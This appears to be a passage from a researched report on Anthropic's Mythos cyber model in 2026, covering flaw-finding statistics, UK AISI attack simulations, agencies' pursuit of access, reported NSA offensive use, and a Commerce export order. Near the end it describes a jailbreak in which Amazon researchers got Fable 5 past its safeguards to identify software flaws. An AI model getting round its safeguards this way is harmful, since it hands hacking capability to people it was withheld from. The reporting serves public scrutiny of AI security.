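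Anthropic's April announcement of "thousands" of high-severity flaws relied largely on the model's own ratings. Six weeks later, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model's estimate of 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical severity. From these rates, Anthropic projected that the existing candidates would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws, which assumes that the unchecked ones would be confirmed at the same rate.

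By November the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those. That rate is generous, because it counts real flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the confirmed findings. The other 3,225 reports they received had not been through the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once, so the reported total includes unconfirmed flaws.

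The dashboard doesn't count **exploitable** flaws, meaning those an attacker could really use. Severity is the nearest substitute, but the model rates it too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

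**Fixed.** Maintainers had fixed 629 flaws by November, about 12% of those reported to them and less than 2% of the candidates.

### Why so few fixes?

In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, reported an even lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called this "a staggering failure". Over the same two months, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670.

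KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sets of figures and found that both 217 and 629 were correct. The larger number includes the 217 and counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Garrity had himself noted in September that the dashboard's larger count stood at 421. By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the two months in which the ledger gained 15, which contradicts the claim that fixing had almost stopped.

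The backlog remains. Anthropic admitted in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) again named human checking as the bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers, and when a model produces reports faster than they can read them, their workload grows before security improves.

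Some of that work is wasted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes 45 reports that Anthropic sent to Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the first 34 he reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity. That is far worse than a 94.2% confirmation rate would suggest, although curl is only one project and is unusually well checked.

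Organizations that own the code they scan do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Outsiders can't check that total, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly, and those fixes don't appear in Anthropic's ledger.

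The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this reliance on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found "something fishy about the data" and considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The ledger has since grown from a few thousand entries to 7,349, but most still show only a hash, a status and severity ratings.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Glasswing was meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learned of them, so the number would also be low if it had succeeded. A flaw that no one has used may still be usable, and an intelligence agency that used one would try to avoid detection.

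### The British institute's test

The fix counts measure how well people handle the model's output. To find out what the model could do in an attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 36% of the institute's tasks at the much easier apprentice level.

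Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real intruder has to get through a whole network. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. On average it got through 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and it shows a large but not enormous improvement over Opus 4.6.

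The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A foreign ministry's network, or the Pentagon's, should be well defended.

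The model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on "The Last Ones" and 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower", according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI says Glasswing's participants had been using this stronger version since April 7. The institute's first test had thus understated how capable their version was. Part of the public argument arose because some people who thought Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at the weaker version's scores.

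### Small models and the same bugs

AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, challenged the idea that this work requires an exceptional model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE reported giving eight small models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model, which anyone can download, worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

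The small models had a great deal of help. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers told the models which parts of the code to look at, described the vulnerability and hinted at the type of bug. Mythos Preview first had to find the right place in operating systems with millions of lines of code.

Searching for a flaw is harder than recognizing one because it takes more time and because the searcher also has to reject all the code that is fine. A reader in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE's models caught the real flaw in 18 of 18 cases but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18.

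Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code) and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones will raise 6,670 alarms, and somebody would have to check 667 of them, on average, for each real flaw. The same model would get a perfect score if a researcher tested it only on flawed functions.

AISLE responded with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. Its software searched an entire codebase instead of snippets picked by a person, and small models again detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. The software also found new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence than the known flaw, because nobody could have steered the search toward bugs they didn't know about.

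An independent attempt to repeat the work had less clear results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar describes running AISLE's software on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD, using two models that anyone can download. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that less certain. Searching 50 files is a fairer test than checking one function, though the researcher still knew that this part of the code contained a flaw.

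AISLE sells a competing approach and Anthropic sells Claude, so both have a commercial interest in the question. Still, AISLE's experiments give good reason to think that a well-designed search with cheap models can find some of the flaws that Anthropic presented as evidence of a leap in capability. They don't show that cheap models can find most of those flaws or build the exploits.

### Was Mythos a break with earlier models?

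Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for a general audience, was among the commentators who cited AISLE's first experiment. He objected that earlier models could already find software flaws and had been improving, and that people alarmed by Mythos had treated another step in that improvement as a sudden break.

Much of the evidence on finding flaws supports him. Anthropic itself wrote in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of them. In the first three weeks of its Claude Security product, customers used one such model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. When Mythos Preview examined curl in the spring, it reported five findings as confirmed, but only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But several AI tools had already searched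 curl, so there may have been little left to find.

The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organizations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that spending, rather than Mythos's abilities, could explain the jump, because Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing for finding flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Spending could also explain Mozilla's tenfold increase, unless Mozilla searched equally hard both times.

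Mythos Preview did show a real jump in building exploits, though models would have reached the same level within the year if the earlier trend had continued. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure this skill, into a single score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

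A model that can build a working exploit can also use it to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. This may be why both Cloudflare (an Anthropic partner) and curl's maintainers noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms in the spring. For a security team with more reports than it can review, fewer false alarms may be more useful than additional findings.

The warning could have been justified even if Newport is right about continuity, because a model that improves steadily can still reach the point where an attack that used to require a skilled team no longer does. His argument is more relevant to what an agency could gain from Mythos over other models. An agency that wanted to find flaws in its own software could have found many of them with a cheaper model and a larger budget. One that wanted working exploits had a reason to ask for Mythos, and to ask soon, because Anthropic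 expected other companies to have similar models before long.

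## April and May 2026: How agencies sought access to Mythos

Six weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, several of them were asking for access to its newest model, Mythos. Because Anthropic had briefed officials before the launch, it is easier to trace how capability findings led to agency demand than it was for earlier models, though much of the evidence still comes from anonymous sources.

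### The briefings

Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported on March 29, without naming its sources, that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

Anthropic briefed senior officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before the launch, according to an unnamed company official cited in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then confirmed on the record that the company had briefed the administration. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder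 confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

*White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and urged them to use the model to look for weaknesses in their systems. On April 23, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to a committee aide cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

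### The queries and the White House meeting

The best evidence of demand is an April 14 email from Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to technology and security chiefs at the Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon. The subject line was "Mythos Model Access". Barbaccia thanked "everyone who has reached out" and said OMB was working with developers and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies".

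Barbaccia did not promise access, give a date or say what agencies would do with the model. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026) describes how an OMB spokesperson played down the email after Bloomberg reported it. The spokesperson said on April 17 that OMB had no policy process under way on the question.

The queries also slightly overstate agencies' interest. An agency can often get an ordinary model through a cloud provider without asking the White House. But Mythos was not on general sale, and agencies had reason to be unsure whether they could deal with Anthropic, so even officials who were only mildly interested had to ask.

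Also on April 17, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) described the administration as seeking wider access to the model. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he answered, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

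Two anonymous administration officials gave Axios very different accounts of the government's interest. One alleged "fear tactics". The other said that "every agency except War" wanted to use Anthropic, and gave the example of the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electric grid and has no stake in the Pentagon's argument over autonomous weapons.

"Every agency" is surely an exaggeration. But the two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could have frightened officials with a true warning. The official who complained of fear tactics agreed that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model", which is itself a reason to want access.

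### Who had the model

Axios published two reports on access in the days after the White House meeting, *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* and *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The table combines them with the Bloomberg story.

| Agency | Position in late April | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos, for an unknown purpose | Two anonymous sources |
| CAISI | Testing it | Earlier press reports, repeated by Axios |
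| CISA | Briefed, but without access | Two anonymous sources on access; an Anthropic official on the briefing |
| Treasury | Negotiating for access, partly to find flaws in its own software | Press reports with no named official |
| Other civilian agencies | Waiting while officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, negotiated for them | Axios, with no named source |

One of Axios' sources said use of Mythos had spread beyond the NSA to other parts of the Pentagon. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. The NSA did not respond to questions, and Anthropic declined to comment.

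The reports do not state whether Anthropic offered Mythos to the NSA or the NSA asked for it. The same source said the NSA was among the roughly 40 organizations to which Anthropic had restricted the model. If the NSA was in that group from the start, it may have had Mythos before most agencies wrote to OMB, and Anthropic may have offered it, which would be evidence that the company wanted the NSA as a user. If the NSA asked for access instead, that would be evidence that the briefings had created demand.

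Anthropic was presenting Mythos as a tool for defenders, yet an agency that both attacks and defends had the model before CISA, whose whole job is defense, including helping banks and power plants protect themselves. CISA's staff and resource shortages are a simpler explanation for its lack of access than the suspicion that the defensive purpose was a pretext. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's efforts to get access.

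Sources also disagree about whether CISA was already testing Mythos in April. *Anthropic Holds Talks with Trump Administration Over Mythos AI Usage*, from the Ukrainian defense news site Militarnyi, lists it among the agencies doing so. The Axios account fits better with what followed, since CISA reportedly received full access only in June. That date comes from Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026), which relays a report based on a US official and another person familiar with the matter.

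### What the military told Congress

In April 2026, two Pentagon leaders said on the record what they wanted from AI in cyber operations. One was Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), she told the House Armed Services Committee on April 21 that it was "imperative we adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed". She wanted AI for the whole range of cyber operations and said that a "purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". She also wanted AI to take over routine work in lower-risk areas, so that the military's best hackers could concentrate on tasks that need rare skills.

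Google had said in February that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. Sutton, a national-security official, cited this just before calling for rapid adoption, using a developer's warning about its own model as part of the argument for acquiring AI quickly. The warning supported buying frontier models in general, but nothing in the testimony suggests that it made the Pentagon more interested in Gemini.

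General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 28 that Cyber Command was using AI in "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Exploitation here means getting into an opponent's systems and using that access. Some of the command's pilot projects were already affecting operations, and a five-year plan guided part of the work.

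Neither official named Mythos or Anthropic when describing these needs. The military would not have set up a five-year plan and a series of working pilot projects in the three weeks between Anthropic's announcement and Rudd's testimony, so it must have wanted AI for hacking before the announcement. People who already wanted such a tool learned from Anthropic's finding where they might get a better one.

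### The argument over 70 more organizations

In late April, Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more companies and organizations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the White House objected, and an anonymous administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg on April 29 (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Press reports gave two reasons for the objection, with very different implications.

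One concern was security, because each new user is another way the model could reach a criminal or a foreign government. Anthropic's controls had already failed once. On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, according to a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg saw. This concern would apply to any dangerous model, whether or not the government wanted to use it.

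The other reported reason was computing capacity. A model runs on a limited supply of chips, so new users can slow it down for everyone else or force the developer to ration access. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials feared the expansion would hamper the government's use of Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was among those who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the added capacity would take time to arrive.

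Anthropic disputed this. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in others. The administration's only official comment, from a White House official to the Journal, was about balancing innovation with security.

If the report about capacity is right, officials were willing to leave dozens of organizations without a tool for finding their own flaws to protect the government's use of it. That is stronger evidence of demand than any official's enthusiasm. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* went further and suggested that the government had apparently tried to monopolize the model. That claim is too strong, since dozens of companies already had Mythos and nobody reported an attempt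 to take it away from them.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about twice as many new organizations as the White House had opposed adding, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said it decided this after working closely with the government and others for several weeks, which implies some kind of settlement but doesn't reveal its terms.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI courted the same agencies with less alarming findings. It had rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cyber risk, the level below Critical, and on April 14 it announced a variant called GPT-5.4-Cyber that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) offered the variant to vetted security firms, organizations and researchers. The variant can also analyze compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software ships, without the source code. Defenders do this to study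 malware. It would also be useful to a spy agency, which rarely has the source code of the software its targets run.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. In the model's safety report, OpenAI again chose a "High" rating, after tests on widely used, well-defended software in which the model failed to produce any working exploit of critical severity. CAISI tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities before release, so OpenAI also had an official way to share its findings with the government.

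On May 7 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it said was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not intended to be much more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a known flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With access for vetted users, the same model wrote one but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a test service.

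An agency that joined OpenAI's program got roughly the same capabilities as the public, with fewer refusals. Anthropic was withholding Mythos itself from the public, which gave agencies a stronger reason to think they were missing something.

OpenAI promoted its product more openly. On April 21 it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington to about 50 federal cyber defenders, most of whom did day-to-day security work. Some came from national-security agencies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the audience that the company hoped to work with departments on their most important uses.

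Later that month OpenAI published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan that called for "urgency, not panic" and listed "national security missions" among the government work OpenAI wanted to support. The plan also criticized limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners". It did not name Anthropic, but few readers would have missed the reference. OpenAI was competing for government users by promising wider access.

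OpenAI drew a room full of federal staff with a model it considered safe enough to offer in its ordinary form to thousands of verified defenders. This fits poorly with the theory that alarm attracted the agencies, although some of the staff may have come because Anthropic had announced Mythos two weeks earlier.

OpenAI also warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models where it could not see how customers used them. That is a sensible precaution against misuse, but an agency planning a secret operation would be unlikely to want a company to read its prompts. These terms suited a department's network defenders better than its intelligence officers.

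### Allied governments

Britain was the first foreign government known to have Mythos. Its AI Security Institute had evaluated the model before the rollout, and the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute. Testing the model for danger thus gave an intelligence agency a way to use it, although the reports don't describe what the agency did with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei heads to the White House* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulators also wanted access.

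The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to Mythos without success, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May (quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission's AI Office. Commission officials then traveled to San Francisco to negotiate, and by June 1 Anthropic had made an offer, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026). The two sides still had to agree on how much of the EU's systems Anthropic would see while officials used the model on them.

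Regnier said access mattered "to get a clear picture of the potential risks". The Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency are not strictly national-security buyers, and a regulator has reason to study a model even if it never intends to use it. Meanwhile, in the week of April 20, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

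In an April interview with the Financial Times, Amodei said Anthropic was "excited" for the United States and its allies to use the technology "to defend Ukraine, to defend Taiwan", though not against their own people. These remarks are much closer to a pitch than anything in the April 7 announcement. They make it hard to argue that the company was indifferent to government business, but a developer can want that business and still believe its own warnings.

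### What the finding changed

Mythos is the clearest case so far of a finding about a model's dangerous capabilities reaching national-security buyers. Anthropic confirmed the briefings, and Barbaccia's email shows that agencies followed up. There is also good evidence that the agencies relied on the finding. The departments asked for Mythos by name when it was known mainly for hacking, and the Treasury reportedly wanted it for finding software flaws.

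It is harder to tell whether agencies would have wanted Mythos without the finding. The strongest evidence that the finding mattered is the White House's change of position. The White House had at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, but by April 29 it was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain risk designation and use new models, including Mythos. An anonymous source quoted in Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described the effort as a way to "save face and bring em back in".

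Other pressures also favored access. A judge had blocked the government-wide ban in March, before the announcement, and some officials already considered the feud counterproductive. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that other agencies did not want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". But these pressures don't explain why agencies were asking for Mythos in particular within a week of its debut.

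The Pentagon's leaders were unmoved, and on April 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic". The Pentagon could still use older Claude models while the lawsuits continued, but without the latest updates. OpenAI and Google had agreed to its terms for classified work. The NSA reportedly used Mythos despite these alternatives, which suggests some people there thought it offered something the others did not, at least before GPT-5.5 came out.

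CAISI routinely tests leading models and would probably have noticed the ability even if Anthropic had said nothing. But Anthropic's warning brought Mythos to the attention of senior officials before release, and the restriction gave agencies a reason to compete for access. Agencies therefore probably acted sooner, and with more political backing, than they would have after a quiet launch. The reports mention no price or contract for any agency's use of Mythos, so they show demand for access but not that it earned Anthropic any money.

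### Attack, defense or an early look

Most of the stated motives were defensive. The Treasury wanted to check its own software, and the Energy Department was concerned about the grid. Many agencies also run old systems that are hard to patch, so a tool that quickly finds the worst flaws would help them. Barbaccia's plan for a modified version with safeguards fits defense better than attack.

The intelligence agencies' aims were less clear. A person familiar with several of them told Defense One that they wanted "secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well", but did not specify whose networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command who now works at the consulting firm PwC, saw "huge potential" for the government's offensive hackers, but also warned that an agency exploiting a flaw abroad would have to defend American infrastructure against the same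 attack.

Some officials mainly wanted to know what capabilities to expect. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Mythos had left national-defense officials deeply uncertain about how to judge cyber risk, and said that giving it to a single hacker was like turning an ordinary soldier into a special forces operator. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An agency that believed this had reason to get Mythos quickly, even if only for defense, so that it could learn what an enemy would soon be able to do and fix its own worst security flaws first.

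The NSA had reason to want Mythos for all of these purposes. In April the organizations with access were mostly scanning their own systems, and Axios could not find out whether the NSA was doing the same. Accounts of its offensive use emerged only that summer.

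## June to August 2026: Offensive use at the NSA and export controls

On June 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Eight days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the newest version of the model, and parts of the NSA lost access to it as a result. Officials both valued and feared Mythos because it seemed unusually good at breaking into computers.

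### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The engineers were "forward-deployed", the industry's term for a supplier's staff who work at a customer's site and adapt the product to the customer's needs. They were showing NSA officials how to use Mythos and building custom applications, according to Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The agency had first used the model on its own systems and then to look for flaws in Microsoft's. It was exploring offensive uses next.

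The newspaper's sources thought Mythos would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries like China or Iran, but this does not establish that the NSA had used it that way. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, wrote that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only in setup. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

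The work would not obviously have broken Anthropic's rules, because by January the company's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had launched Mythos as a tool for defenders. A source close to the company, quoted in The Canary, offered a way to reconcile the two: "The best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack." Red teams work on that principle, but an agency does not fix American networks by breaking into Iranian ones.

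Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) called the arrangement legally murky because of the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had already authorized the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation, according to a New York Times story of May 23 reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US officials said Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract for the agency. The contract was the first sign that agencies' interest in Mythos might earn the company money. But the Times described the authorization as a way to work around a shortage of advanced chips, so hacking skill may not have been the only reason for it.

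If the report about the engineers is right, it is also good evidence that Anthropic wanted the NSA as a user. Skilled engineers are expensive, and the company would probably not have sent six of them to an agency it didn't want to keep as a user.

### The August reports about foreign networks

In mid-August, news sites reported that the NSA was testing Mythos against other countries' networks. The headline of *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site, described secret tests on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Antipov linked to the source, a New York Times story of August 16, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

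The Times was more careful than the Russian headline. It cited current and former officials who described tests to gauge the model's "potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks". An agency can run such tests on a copy of a foreign network in its own laboratory. The Times also wrote that the NSA was "seeking out potential weaknesses in adversarial networks" in the four countries, which sounds more like work on real systems. The officials called the use "experimental" and did not describe a successful break-in.

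Retellings of the Times story are not additional evidence. But the Times did its own reporting, so its story supports the Financial Times account from June, although the two newspapers may have shared some sources.

| Claim | Evidence by late August |
|---|---|
| The NSA tested Mythos on US government systems | Anonymous officials, in several news reports |
| About six Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA | Anonymous sources, in the Financial Times |
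| The NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks | Anonymous current and former officials, in the Times |
| The NSA used Mythos in a live break-in abroad | None in these reports |
| Anthropic had a classified contract for the NSA's use | Officials said in May that the two sides were finalizing one; they gave no price |

The August story is better evidence of demand for Mythos than of its use in operations. Senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official who had recently left the government said shutting off the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

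The Pentagon's behavior supports the officials' claims about Mythos's value, though officials who want to keep a tool have reason to exaggerate. The Pentagon said it had replaced Claude on close to 100% of the military systems that once used the version for classified networks. It did not allow Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code, yet it let the NSA keep Mythos, which came from the same supplier and fell under the same ban. The obvious difference was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, and officials evidently did not think other suppliers' models were good enough for that work.

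### The Commerce Department's order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that users might be able to jailbreak the models, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. Lawfare's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* cites The Wall Street Journal for this account. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing.

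At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made pre-release testing voluntary and avoided a licensing system. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department used an older power to send an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the Commerce order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The essay also raised the legal question of whether a developer has exported anything when someone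 abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the reason was that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had tried without success to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that the White House was worried about China getting access.

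Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what Amazon found. The company had seen the technique expose a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

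Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the abilities Amazon had described were not cutting-edge.

The government's fear was more reasonable than this comparison suggests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the safeguards keep the public from using its full hacking ability. Someone who finds a small gap in them might later find a larger one. Anthropic itself thought people would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. On June 13, David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of recklessly releasing Fable 5,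 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials during the talks that followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The letter listed these partners in an annex and dropped their license requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organizations regained access this way, but Fable 5 stayed off the market.

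The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and set aside computing power for government research.

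Members of Congress were still dissatisfied with the department's explanation. A June 18 letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. In August, senators including Mark Warner of Virginia complained of an "undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

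### Why an export order cut off the NSA

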